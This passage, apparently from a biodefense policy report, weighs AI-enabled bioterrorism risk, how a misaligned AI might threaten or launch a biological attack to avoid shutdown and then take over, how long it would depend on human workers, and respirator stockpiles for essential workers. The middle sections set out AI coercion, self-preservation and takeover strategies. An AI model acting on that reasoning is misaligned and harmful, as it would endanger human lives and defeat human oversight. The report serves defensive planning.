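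By every estimate, the risk is low and capable AI would multiply it by two to seven. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti drew on the first survey and all the estimates are based on judgment. His range for the annual chance with AI is 0.15 to 13 percent. If his central figures held for a decade, capable AI would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic from about 1.5 percent to almost 10 percent.

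The skeptics' best evidence is the trial that Parry and colleagues' forecasters were trying to predict. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Of those with access to AI, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Transformer reports that participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

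But the trial used mid-2025 models, which newer ones have far surpassed. It also tested only novices, so it does not show how much the models would help skilled people. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled researcher who already has the manual skills and needs help with the rest.

More recent evidence about motive is suggestive but weak. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Someone who asks for such help may never attempt an attack, and people hide their location for many reasons. Still, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that leading AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major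 AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. Planners should expect capable attackers to be more numerous than the historical record implies, though probably still very few.

### Why partial defense always counts

Because a mass-casualty attacker has no threshold to reach, every life saved reduces the attacker's success. Suppose an attack would kill D people without any defense, and a measure reaches a share s of them and saves a share e of those it reaches. Deaths fall to D × (1 − s × e). If D is 1 million, s is 10 percent and e is 80 percent, the measure saves 80,000 people. Reaching twice as many would save 160,000. Money spent on the measure therefore saves lives even when coverage is low. If the disease is contagious, the benefit may be larger, because people who avoid infection do not pass it on.

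The main complication is that attackers can choose their targets. For example, an attack with a non-contagious agent might kill 100,000 people in one city or 90,000 in another. If a government program cuts the first figure to 60,000, an attacker who knows this will choose the second city, and the program will have saved 10,000 lives instead of 40,000. If the two cities had been equally vulnerable, it would have saved nobody from that attacker. The program would still save lives if the attacker did not know about it, or if a natural outbreak hit the first city. But against a well-informed attacker, measures that work everywhere, or that can be moved to wherever the attack occurs, save more lives than heavy protection of a few famous targets.

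### Aiming for extinction and falling short

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction or the collapse of civilization in the near to medium term, though it is theoretically possible. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, forecasters with strong track records in a 2022 tournament put the risk of engineered pathogens causing a catastrophe at 0.8 percent and extinction at 0.01 percent, while biorisk experts put them at 3 percent and 1 percent. These forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI, but the lower estimates for extinction fit Vermeer's point that some communities would isolate themselves.

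A group that wants extinction will most likely cause a local or regional disaster, if it causes anything. Suppose it could kill 200,000 people and a defense saves half of them. The group fails by its own standard either way, since almost eight billion people remain, but the defense has saved 100,000 lives, which is reason enough to pay for it. Defense spending should therefore be much the same as it would be against a group that simply wanted a high death toll.

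Better hospitals, however, may not deter a group that believes it can end the world, because it has already misjudged what it can do. Intelligence work that finds such groups early is therefore especially valuable, and Kallenborn and Ackerman think knowing the groups' ideologies makes them easier to find.

The success condition of a mass-casualty attack is therefore a death toll, which defenders can reduce but seldom bring to zero.

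## What a misaligned AI would need to achieve

Planners can study the record of states and terrorist groups, but no AI system is known to have tried to disable humanity with a biological weapon. The case for preparing against one therefore rests on reasoning about what it would need. The usual argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals people would oppose, and that people can still switch it off. Such an AI would have a reason to stop them from being able to do so. It could use coercion, threatening a biological attack unless people leave it running or give it something it needs. It could also carry out an attack that disables humanity, then become more powerful than humanity before people could recover.

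### Threatening an attack to avoid shutdown

In Patel's 2023 podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman compares an AI that could kill most people to a nuclear superpower. A government that caught an AI misbehaving could normally destroy the data centers it runs on. Shulman asks whether the government would still do this once the AI had shown it could kill most of the country's citizens.

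The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a government should accept the death of most of its people rather than lose all power to an AI, since the threat would obviously be a step toward takeover. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and an uncertain future if they gave in, in which they might still catch up with the AI or it might keep a promise to treat people well.

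Time might be the most valuable thing an AI could demand. In Shulman's account, the AI asks people not to interfere while it builds robots and factories that can keep running without human help. Agreeing would be very dangerous, because an AI that no longer needs human workers has less reason to keep them alive.

Biodefense could change whether a rational victim concedes, which under the earlier rule happens when q × L is greater than C. Here C, the expected harm from conceding, comes mostly from the risk of a later takeover. If that risk is r and the takeover would do as much harm as the attack, C equals r × L, and the government should concede when q is greater than r. If defenses would cut the harm from a biological attack to a fraction d of what it would have been, but would do nothing against a later takeover by robots, the government should concede only when q × d is greater than r.

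Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that q is 50 percent and r is 30 percent. An unprotected government should give in, because d is 1 and q × d is 50 percent, which is more than r. If respirators, clean air and food stocks would prevent 60 percent of the harm, d is 0.4 and q × d is 20 percent, which is less than r, so the government should refuse.

The threat is also less credible if the AI relies on people to run its power supply, because carrying out a large enough attack would probably destroy the AI too. People might well believe the threat if they were about to shut the AI down anyway, since it would have little to lose. They would have less reason to believe an AI that was in no danger and wanted more, because it could drop the demand and carry on as before.

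Like a state, an AI could not easily test the weapon on a population, so doubts about it would weaken the threat further. But an AI would not have to worry about catching the disease.

Shulman also told Patel that an AI might attack and then protect only those who surrendered, which could lead many people and states to give in. People who already had respirators and filtered air would have less need of the AI's protection. Biodefense would do nothing about the other kinds of leverage he describes, such as threats against individual leaders or offers of advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind.

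### Disabling humanity without killing everyone

A misaligned AI could make itself secure without killing everyone. The essay *Extinction Attacks* describes the AI's aim as putting humanity in an "unrecoverable position" and gives the example of a nuclear war that kills half the population. Right after the war, humanity might still be slightly more powerful than the AI. But if the AI's power grew faster than humanity could rebuild, the AI would pull ahead and its lead would compound.

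The survivors' capabilities therefore matter more than their number. Four billion people with working power grids and factories could hunt down a hostile AI and disconnect it, but the same number without electricity or fuel might be too busy finding food. The essay cites a scenario by Josh Clymer in which 3 percent of humanity, about 240 million people, survives but is completely disempowered.

The threshold also depends on what the AI already controls. An AI with robots and factories would need to do less damage than one that existed only in rented data centers. Planners therefore cannot name a death toll at which a disabling attack would succeed, although they roughly can for extinction.

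An attack that fell short could be disastrous for the AI. Suppose it meant to kill billions of people but killed 100 million, and investigators understood its role. *Extinction Attacks* suggests that people would probably shut the AI down and delete every copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The AI could prepare for longer to improve its chances, but that would give people more time to discover what it was doing.

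### RAND's extinction study

In a 2025 study, Vermeer's team at RAND set a much higher bar. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They expected to find no conclusive extinction scenario, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed, and they tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

Writing in Scientific American, Vermeer is fairly confident that an AI could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, it could not target everyone. The explosions would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Some people would survive and could rebuild.

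Disease was harder to dismiss because the team thought an AI could probably cause a pandemic with nearly 100 percent lethality. The main obstacle to extinction would then be isolated communities.

Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can manufacture greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made in a year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND study called this possibility a potential falsification of its hypothesis.

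The team concluded that an AI could conceivably cause extinction, but only if it set out to. It would also have to control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it, hide its actions, and be able to keep operating without people. Some people would survive the initial collapse, and the AI would have to kill them without human help.

The survivor arithmetic shows how far apart disabling humanity and exterminating it are. With a population of 8 billion:

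| Share of people killed | Survivors | Why the figure matters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Might be enough to disable humanity, according to *Extinction Attacks* |
| 97% | 240 million | Disempowered survivors in Clymer's scenario |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Vermeer's example of a pathogen that falls short of extinction |
| 99.99995% | 4,000 | About the "few thousand" who Vermeer says could revive the species |

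These are shares of the whole population, not of the people infected. A disease that killed everyone it infected would still leave 800,000 people alive if one person in 10,000 avoided infection. Past a certain point, human survival depends more on isolation than on any weakness in the pathogen.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objected to the whole approach. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that those who seize power rarely kill all their subjects. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population. The same share of humanity today would be about a million people. An AI that had taken control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and whenever it chose.

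The German army had already invaded the Netherlands when Rotterdam was bombed, and it was able to occupy the country. An AI with no soldiers, robots or human allies could not do the same, which weakens the comparison. The bombing is also an example of coercion, since the Dutch could have fought on for a while but judged it pointless. But the Observatory is right that humanity could lose control long before it came close to extinction.

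### How long an AI would need people

The strongest protection against a disabling attack may be that it would also destroy the attacker. The research group AI Impacts argues that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI in something like today's economy. People run the power plants, make the replacement parts and build the chips. Specialized AI chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with only a few key companies at each step. Engineers learn much of the work from each other instead of from manuals.

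According to *Extinction Attacks*, the AI would have to take over power generation and parts of the grid within hours or days. It would then have a few years to reproduce the rest of the supply chain, from mining to chipmaking, in numerous countries. If it failed, it would have gained only those few years from the attack.

AI Impacts considers several ways around this. A superintelligent AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but unless it practiced first, it would be risking its existence on untested skills. Practicing would be hard to hide, because people could notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they could detect a secret intention. Robots as dexterous as people would help, but dexterity isn't enough, since most people can't make a chip. The AI could also persuade or force skilled workers to keep working, but it would have to control many people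 in many countries.

The argument applies only to an AI that cares about surviving. AI Impacts points out that an AI without long-term goals might not care, though it would also have less reason to seize power. The argument is also weaker if the attack leaves some people alive. If 3 percent of humanity survived, the AI might find useful engineers among them, although most specialist teams would have lost nearly all their members.

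A commenter on the AI Impacts post replied that an AI would clearly need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many more. The answer depends partly on how chips fail. If chips last six years on average and fail at a steady rate, a tenth of them would still work after almost 14 years. An AI that could get by on a tenth of the world's chips, with no human customers competing for them, would then have almost 14 years to build a new factory instead of six. If the chips all wore out at about the same age, it would have less time, but it could gain some by keeping spares switched off.

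Better robots would shorten the time that an AI depends on people. Shulman describes a "seed," a set of machines that could make more parts than it lost to decay and gradually rebuild an industrial economy. He told Patel that with today's technology a seed would have to be very large, and that a compact one would be extremely hard to build. But once an AI had several seeds in remote places, it could survive a war that destroyed almost everything else.

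The AI might not have to build the machines itself. Countries that distrust each other may rush to automate their factories and armies to avoid falling behind, and an AI that later gained control of those machines would no longer need the workers they had replaced. According to *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the RAND report also judged that its disease scenario would work only if generally capable robots were common. The paper adds that such robots may be common before long.

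A misaligned AI's dependence on people is a temporary protection, and nobody knows when it will end. Planners could track it by estimating how long a large data center, the grid that powers it and the factories that supply it would keep running with nobody on site. Whichever would fail first limits how soon an AI could do without people. Today the grid would probably fail long before the chips wore out.

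### How many people a takeover would kill

Estimates of AI risk are hard to compare because people use the same words for different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some researchers use "doom" to mean human extinction while others include lesser catastrophes, and that no scientific method can determine the odds. In 2023 Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at about one in four or one in five.

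Ryan Greenblatt asks a narrower question: if misaligned AIs did seize effectively all power, how many people would die? In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that about 50 percent of people would die in expectation and that the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. The 50 percent is an average over many possible outcomes, from almost no deaths to extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he usefully separates the causes of death:

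| Cause | Expected share of people killed | Chance of extinction | Could biodefense help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself | About 25%, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | Yes, if the weapon is biological |
| Industrial expansion afterward | About 30% | 15% | No |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people | No figure, but an 8% chance of many deaths | 4% | Perhaps |

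The rows overlap, so the expected shares do not simply add up.

Industrial expansion would kill people as a side effect. The AI or its successors might build so many factories and power plants that they boiled the oceans or used up the living world as raw material. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive through this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Even an AI that cared about people very slightly might spare them, and he puts the chance that such slight concern would exist and be enough at about 70 percent. One commenter on the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Respirators and vaccines would make no difference either way, because the AI would already hold all the power.

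An AI's slight concern for people would do much less to prevent deaths during the takeover, when killing people might help it win. Greenblatt expects more of these deaths if the AI is weaker, because it would be less confident of winning while people were alive to resist. But it might also spare people to keep human allies. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. He notes that some measures could reduce these deaths even if they did not stop an eventual takeover, and biodefense is an obvious candidate.

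His figures imply a rough upper limit on how many people biodefense could save if a takeover succeeds. The 25 percent applies only in the 85 percent of cases where industrial expansion does not kill everyone, so the takeover itself would kill about 0.85 × 25, or 21 percent of humanity, which is about 1.7 billion people. Biodefense would save fewer than that, because other weapons would cause some of these deaths and some of the people saved might die later. A defense that made the takeover fail would be worth much more, because it would also prevent the deaths from industrial expansion.

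In a response to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin expects either few deaths or something close to extinction. He gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1 percent of people, a 29 percent chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant alive under its total control, and an 8 percent chance of something in between. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover does happen, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

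Levin doubts that people would passively let industrial expansion kill them. If the oceans were boiling, he argues, they would fight desperately and either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that societies can absorb damage up to a point and then fail suddenly. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories hold deaths down until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

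The airliner comparison is not very convincing, because passengers all suffer the same crash, while humanity is spread across the planet, as Vermeer's team stressed. The argument about sudden failure is better and matters for a biodefense budget. If Levin is right, spending that keeps hospitals, power grids and factories from being overwhelmed could make the difference between a small death toll and an enormous one. Greenblatt's estimates put more weight on intermediate death tolls, where extra protection saves lives roughly in proportion to the number of people it covers. Both men think their disagreement should make little difference to what most people do.

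### Would visible defenses deter an AI?

Snyder-Beattie suggests that good response measures could make biological weapons less appealing to an AI, but this depends on what else the AI could do. Suppose an attack has a chance p of disabling humanity, success is worth V to the AI, and its best alternative is worth W. If failure is worth nothing because people would then shut the AI down, attacking is its better option only when p × V is greater than W. If V is 100 and W is 30, the attack needs a greater than 30 percent chance of success, so defenses that lowered p from 50 to 20 percent would deter the AI.

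Governments could not count on bluffing, because an AI that could read purchasing records and test results might know better than any foreign government whether stockpiled respirators still worked. *Extinction Attacks* suggests that humanity could also discourage an attack by responding strongly to other global threats. If so, a poor response to a natural pandemic would weaken deterrence.

Denial has an advantage over the threat of retaliation in deterring a misaligned AI. Shulman told Patel that mutual destruction might not deter an AI much. Developers constantly create and end copies of AI systems during training, so the resulting AI may care little whether any one copy survives. It might accept losing almost all of its copies if a few could rebuild. Defenses that kept humanity functioning would still give such an AI less reason to attack, because they would lower its chance of gaining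 anything.

But a deterred AI could bargain with people, pursue its goals quietly on a small scale, or behave well for decades while people gave it more and more authority. *Extinction Attacks* points out that all of these options leave it free to attack later. In that case, the defenses would have delayed an attack, and the value of the delay would depend on whether people or the AI used the time better. Researchers might discover that the AI was misaligned, or a safer model might replace it. If robots spread first, however, the AI could return to the same plan with a better chance of success and less need for people.

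Waiting could also be risky for the AI. Shulman notes that it might act early to avoid discovery or replacement by a newer model. For an AI in that position, W might be only 10, which would make an attack with a 20 percent chance of success worth trying. The same defenses would no longer deter it, but they would still cut its chance of success from 50 percent to 20 percent.

An AI could also achieve its goals in a way that biodefense would not prevent. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the most plausible story is that people hand AIs everything they need. Shulman describes a country finding that its largely automated military no longer obeys orders. An AI in command of such a force would have little use for a pathogen. Biodefense is therefore likely to matter most earlier, when an AI is already very good at science but controls few machines.

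Finally, the AI might not weigh its options rationally. Levin argues that when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona, and that some dangerous future systems may fail in similar ways. An AI in that state might attack even if it had no prospect of winning and depended on people for its own survival. Deterrence is therefore too uncertain to justify much spending by itself. A planner should buy defenses for the lives and services they would preserve, and treat any deterrent effect as a bonus.

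One defense against an AI may conflict with defending against other attackers. *Extinction Attacks* proposes keeping the AI supply chain reliant on human labor and keeping data centers connected to national power grids, so that an AI could not be sure of surviving its own attack. Ordinary biodefense might instead favor automating power plants, since an automated plant keeps running when its operators are ill. That would help against a state or a terrorist group, but it could remove an AI's reason to keep the operators alive. Equipping the operators to work safely through an outbreak avoids the conflict, because the plant keeps running and people can still switch off the power.

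## Keeping essential workers alive and at work

Most people can stay home during a severe outbreak only while essential workers keep going to work. Respirators for those workers would cost little by the standards of national defense. The harder tasks are deciding who should get them, delivering them in time and persuading frightened workers to stay on the job.

### How services could collapse

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Wildfire" scenario in which a pandemic stops essential services. A visibly deadly disease spreads so easily that it infects most essential workers even while everybody else stays home. Some workers die, and others refuse to work for fear of infecting their families. Some households then stop receiving food, water or heating. People leave home to search for supplies, which spreads the disease and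 disrupts services further. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues think this could happen even if the real risk of infection were low, because workers act on the risk they perceive.

In the "Stealth" scenario, the infection causes few or no symptoms at first, so nobody tries to stop it and it reaches most of humanity. Serious illness follows years later. Power plants and waterworks could then lose much of their staff at about the same time, and respirators would come too late for people already infected.

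A Wildfire disease would have to kill more than a fifth of the people known to have it and spread more easily than the Omicron variant of COVID-19 probably did. Gopal and colleagues put the chance of one arising naturally at no more than 0.1 percent a year. They consider deliberate attacks and accidents in state weapons programs more likely sources.

Some evidence supports the first steps of the Wildfire scenario, but little supports the last. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, a study by Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues for the nonprofit ALLFED, cites the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Rice yields fell by 12 percent across Liberia and by up to 25 percent in the worst-hit districts, largely because people were afraid of infection, although far fewer people caught Ebola than later caught COVID-19. During COVID-19, a third of US water utilities had staff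 shortages that affected their operations, but the country managed the disruption. No modern industrial country has gone through the whole sequence, so nobody knows how many workers one could lose before services collapsed.

### Which jobs count

Gopal and colleagues class workers in food, water, power and law enforcement as "primary essential" because society would break down without them. This group also includes workers who make more protective equipment. "Secondary essential" workers repair machines and make parts. Without them, the primary services would start to fail after weeks or months. Health and social care workers are "life-saving" but not strictly essential. If they all stayed home, everyone who needed urgent care would die, but most people would survive.

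If respirators were scarce, Gopal and colleagues would therefore give them to water and power workers before nurses. This order is hard to accept, and it may underrate the importance of hospitals, because a technician who knows no hospital will treat him may be less willing to go to work. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Within each service, some people are much harder to replace than others. Electricity control rooms need specialized operators who work close together, and during COVID-19 a single infection could put a whole shift into quarantine. Mulhall and colleagues note that a company without a good plan could run out of operators within weeks. Nuclear plants need refueling every 18 to 24 months, which brings hundreds of specialists together. Food processing is vulnerable because its workers stand close together in loud rooms where they have to shout. US meat processing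 fell by as much as 40 percent at the worst point of the pandemic.

Other essential jobs need little or no protective equipment. Gopal and colleagues would not give special protection to someone who works alone and avoids rooms that anyone else has used in the past four to six hours. Many cable repairs meet these conditions. Reorganizing a job so that people do not share air can free a respirator for someone else.

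### Why the counts range from 12 to 45 million

Published estimates of how many US workers would need protection to prevent collapse range from 12 million to 45 million. The difference comes mostly from how much of normal life each estimate tries to preserve. Mulhall and colleagues built a low count and a high count from employment data, which shows where the extra workers come from:

| Group | Low count | High count |
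|---|---|---|
| Food and agriculture | 5.7 million | 11 million |
| Health care | 3.3 million | 17 million |
| Utilities, transport, manufacturing and other services | 4.5 million | 15.5 million |
| Military | 0.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Total | About 14 million | About 45 million |

The low count assumes that restaurants and shops close, somebody delivers food to people's homes, and hospitals postpone non-urgent care. It includes only a fifth of health care workers, while the high count includes all of them. That accounts for almost 14 million of the 31 million difference between the counts.

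Official definitions give even larger numbers. In *Estimated N95 Respirator Needs for Nonhealthcare Essential Workers in the United States*, Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues used the federal government's 2020 guidance to count 85.2 million essential workers outside health care. That total includes 15.6 million people in sales, 10.4 million in education, and some clergy. The guidance described work that normally keeps critical industries running, so it is a poor way to identify who must leave home when going out could be fatal.

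Planners can base the first purchase on the low count of essential workers, so they don't have to choose a single number in advance. Later purchases can extend protection to people whose work matters more as the months pass.

### How far the supply falls short

Mulhall and colleagues then compared the need for respirators with the supply during the first three months of an extreme pandemic. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The inputs included the number of workers, the share who would need something better than a disposable mask, and replacements for lost or broken equipment.

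The central estimate was that 27 million workers would need 33 million highly protective respirators (90 percent range: 16 to 65 million). National, military and hospital stockpiles held about 1.5 million, less than 5 percent of the need. Adding stock from manufacturers, shops and private workplaces raised the supply to 7.1 million. Even the top of the range for supply, 12 million, was below the bottom of the range for need, 16 million.

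Almost 5 million of the available respirators were in private workplaces, where people use them against hazards such as dust and fumes. A government could collect many of them from businesses that close during a pandemic, but only if it had already worked out who owned them and how to move them.

The study took some of its supply figures from old surveys and market reports, covered only a few sectors in one country, and left out most of the difficulty of delivering food to millions of homes. The exact size of the shortage is therefore uncertain, but it is very likely to be large.

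### Choosing a respirator

The main equipment options differ in how well they seal and how often they need replacing. The figures below are approximate. The protection factors assume the equipment fits, and the daily costs assume six months of use.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Share of particles that gets in | Price | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | More than 10% | $0.05–$0.10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
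| Disposable N95 | 10–100 | 1–10% | $0.50–$1 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100–1,000 or more | 1% or less | $20–$80 | $0.10–$0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | About 0.01% | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 |

An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. A powered respirator uses a fan to push filtered air into a hood or mask, so air leaks outward instead of inward.

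The N95 figures may overstate the protection workers would get. Gopal and colleagues cite tests in which correctly worn N95s blocked 79 to 90 percent of coronavirus particles, a protection factor of about 5 to 10. Loosely worn masks blocked as little as 57 percent, a factor of just over 2.

Elastomeric respirators are the best value if they perform as advertised. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a typical one has a protection factor of about 100, and that some models also filter the air the wearer breathes out. If an infected worker and a colleague both wear one of these models, about 1 in 100 of the particles the worker breathes out escapes into the room, and the colleague breathes in about 1 in 100 of those. This cuts the colleague's exposure by a factor of about 10,000, which Snyder-Beattie thinks would stop even measles. With ordinary exhalation valves, which let breath out unfiltered,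 the factor would be only about 100.

It would also be about 100 for an environment-to-human threat, because the source is contaminated soil or dust, which can't be masked. Snyder-Beattie sees a decent chance that 100 would be enough against mirror bacteria, but workers might need extra protection, such as filtered air blown over the respirator.

If two people share a room for eight hours and take off their respirators together for five minutes, they are unprotected for about 1 percent of the shift, which is enough to reduce their combined protection factor from 10,000 to about 95. A workplace that buys excellent respirators but keeps a crowded lunchroom therefore loses most of the benefit. Staggered meals or a well-ventilated place to eat would preserve much more of it.

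The most serious disagreement is about fit. Gopal and colleagues say that elastomeric respirators cannot give most users even tenfold protection without fit testing, which checks the seal on each wearer's face, and that testing huge numbers of workers is not feasible. Snyder-Beattie says that one newer model fits 90 percent of faces on the first try without training. The newer design may explain some of this gap, but not all of it. Even if Snyder-Beattie is right, 3 million of 30 million workers would still have a poor fit. If those workers got only tenfold protection in equally contaminated air, they would breathe in slightly more particles than the other 27 million combined.

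A government could largely settle this question by trying the chosen respirator model on a few thousand workers before buying millions. CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* recommends that employers with fit-tested staff stockpile the models those workers already use, so that the workers do not need a new initial fit test.

Powered respirators would avoid most fitting problems. The Latecomer's *Essential Workers Need Essential Protection* argues that they are far more comfortable than most masks, although Gopal and colleagues call current models noisy and often uncomfortable. Price is the bigger obstacle, since 30 million would cost $18 billion to $75 billion. Gopal and colleagues want a new design that costs about $200, which would cut the total to $6 billion. For now, a sensible stockpile would be mostly elastomeric respirators, with some powered ones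 for people in the most dangerous jobs and for those who can't get a seal, including many men with beards.

### What 30 million respirators would cost

Snyder-Beattie proposes a stockpile of 30 million elastomeric respirators, slightly more than one for each worker in Mulhall and colleagues' central estimate. The stockpile would cost $1.5 billion at about $50 per respirator, the price his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had paid for one. Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that mass production and cheaper silicone could lower the price to $10 and the total to $300 million. Even the higher total is less than a tenth of the $20 billion that Nabi counted for pandemic preparedness in one year.

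The total cost depends slightly more on the price than on the disputed number of workers. Going from 12 million workers to 45 million multiplies the cost by almost four, while raising the price from $10 to $50 multiplies it by five. Spending a little on better manufacturing before placing a large order could therefore pay for itself.

Disposable masks are no cheaper than reusable respirators, because each worker needs so many. A worker who used one N95 per shift would need about 130 in six months. Supplying 30 million workers would take 3.9 billion masks and cost roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* estimates that an equivalent supply of elastomeric respirators would take up only 1.5 percent as much warehouse space.

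The stockpile's shelf life is less certain. Snyder-Beattie says current testing suggests 20 years, which would spread the cost to between $15 million and $75 million a year. The Federation gives 10 years for many facepieces and five for filters. With a 10-year life, the facepieces alone would cost $30 million to $150 million a year, and the filters would need replacing every five years.

### What is actually in storage

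The US bought 375,000 elastomeric respirators for its national stockpile in 2021 and distributed 96,000 of them while studying how to use them more widely. Mulhall and colleagues assumed the remaining 279,000 were still in storage. The stockpile also had about 540 million N95s in 2022, up from 24 million in January 2020. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that 540 million would last 50 million essential workers barely 10 days at one mask a day. Many states have begun getting rid of the equipment they bought in 2020 as it expires.

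Philanthropists are trying to fill part of the gap. ProEquip, which receives money from Coefficient Giving, is working toward stockpiling and distributing enough equipment for essential workers in the United States. It has not yet reached that goal, so planners should not count on those respirators until they have been stockpiled.

Britain also plans to keep building its PPE stockpiles as part of a £1 billion health protection strategy (Hornbeck, 2026, *UK Health Security Agency to expand PPE stockpile*). For essential services, the size of the stockpile matters less than how much of it would go to people outside hospitals.

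### Getting respirators to workers in time

Snyder-Beattie imagines power and water workers waking up to find respirators on their doorsteps. The main obstacle would be knowing where the workers live and which jobs they still do, rather than the number of packages, since the US Postal Service delivers about 24 million a day. Gopal and colleagues want governments to keep lists of this information up to date and to sign delivery contracts before a crisis.

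Lists will miss some of the most important workers. About 41 percent of US crop workers are undocumented, according to Mulhall and colleagues, and many would have good reason not to give the government an address. The Federation of American Scientists suggests keeping at least one reusable respirator for each critical worker at the workplace instead. Each takes up about as much space as a large coffee mug. This would reach undocumented workers more easily and avoid relying on deliveries in the first days. But workers would still have to travel in to collect their respirators unless employers sent them home with one at the first warning.

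Employers who store respirators at work may let filters expire or forget to buy respirators for new staff. Central warehouses are easier to inspect, and their stock can go wherever an attack occurs. It makes sense to use both, with one respirator per worker on site and a central reserve for replacements and for workplaces without usable ones. The reserve would also help correct the kind of uneven distribution that the National Safety Council describes from COVID-19, when some industries and regions received priority.

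If infections double every three days, respirators that arrive 12 days late reach workers when there are 16 times as many infections. The first respirators should therefore go to the people who make and deliver the rest. Mulhall and colleagues estimated that equipping them would take about 270,000 respirators, while the national stockpile held about 440,000 elastomeric and powered ones. The ranges for the two figures overlap, so the stockpile might fall short, but it is probably large enough to keep production going, though not to protect the whole country.

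Workplace rules can cause delays too. US employers who require staff to wear respirators must normally run a program that includes medical evaluations and fit tests. During COVID-19, regulators temporarily relaxed the requirement for annual fit tests but still required an initial one, as Fechter-Leggett and colleagues note. The Federation wants regulators to announce in advance which rules they would relax. Relaxing paperwork rules would be reasonable, but a seal check is worth keeping wherever there is time for one.

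### Keeping people at work

A respirator prevents illness, but workers who have one may still be too afraid to come to work. Suppose a hypothetical water utility has 100 operators and needs 75 at work. In a severe outbreak, 25 fall ill and another 30 stay home out of fear, which leaves 45. If respirators prevented all the illness but reassured nobody, the utility would have 70 operators, still too few. If half of the frightened operators also came back, it would have 85.

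These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence about how many workers would stay home in a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19. US government planners project absence rates of up to 40 percent in an extreme pandemic. Gopal and colleagues list as open questions how willing workers would be to risk their lives and how social media would affect that willingness. They also warn that a few credible stories of workers infecting and killing their families could keep many others at home.

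Workers can't see a respirator's protection factor, but they notice when colleagues fall ill. This is the best argument for equipment that is safer than it strictly needs to be. Governments can help by letting workers try the respirators before a crisis and by having people the workers trust, including union representatives, watch the tests. The Federation notes that several unions already support reusable respirators.

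Workers' families need protection as well. Giving respirators to two relatives of each of 30 million workers would bring the total to 90 million respirators, which would cost $900 million to $4.5 billion. If the pathogen spreads from person to person, this may not be the best use of the money, since relatives who stay home are exposed mainly through the worker. Better protection for workers on the job and during their commute would often do more.

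Some workers could instead live at their workplaces. During COVID-19, staff at some water plants, electricity grid centers and factories making materials for protective equipment stayed on site for about a month. In some cases, a replacement team quarantined at home before taking over. Living on site protects both workers and their families by keeping them apart, but few people would accept it for long without generous pay. Bad housing can also increase the danger. Migrant farmworkers who lived in crowded, unsanitary employer housing had more infections and preventable deaths.

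On-site housing is one of five measures that Mulhall and colleagues recommend for a country that is still short of respirators when an extreme pandemic begins:

- Collect unused respirators from private businesses and give them to the workers who need them most.
- Clean workplace air with filters, ventilation or germicidal ultraviolet light, and keep shifts apart.
- House workers safely on site.
- Deal with the poverty and insecure legal status that expose many workers to infection, for example by banning utility shutoffs.
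- Prepare other ways to provide food, water and power if the normal systems fail.

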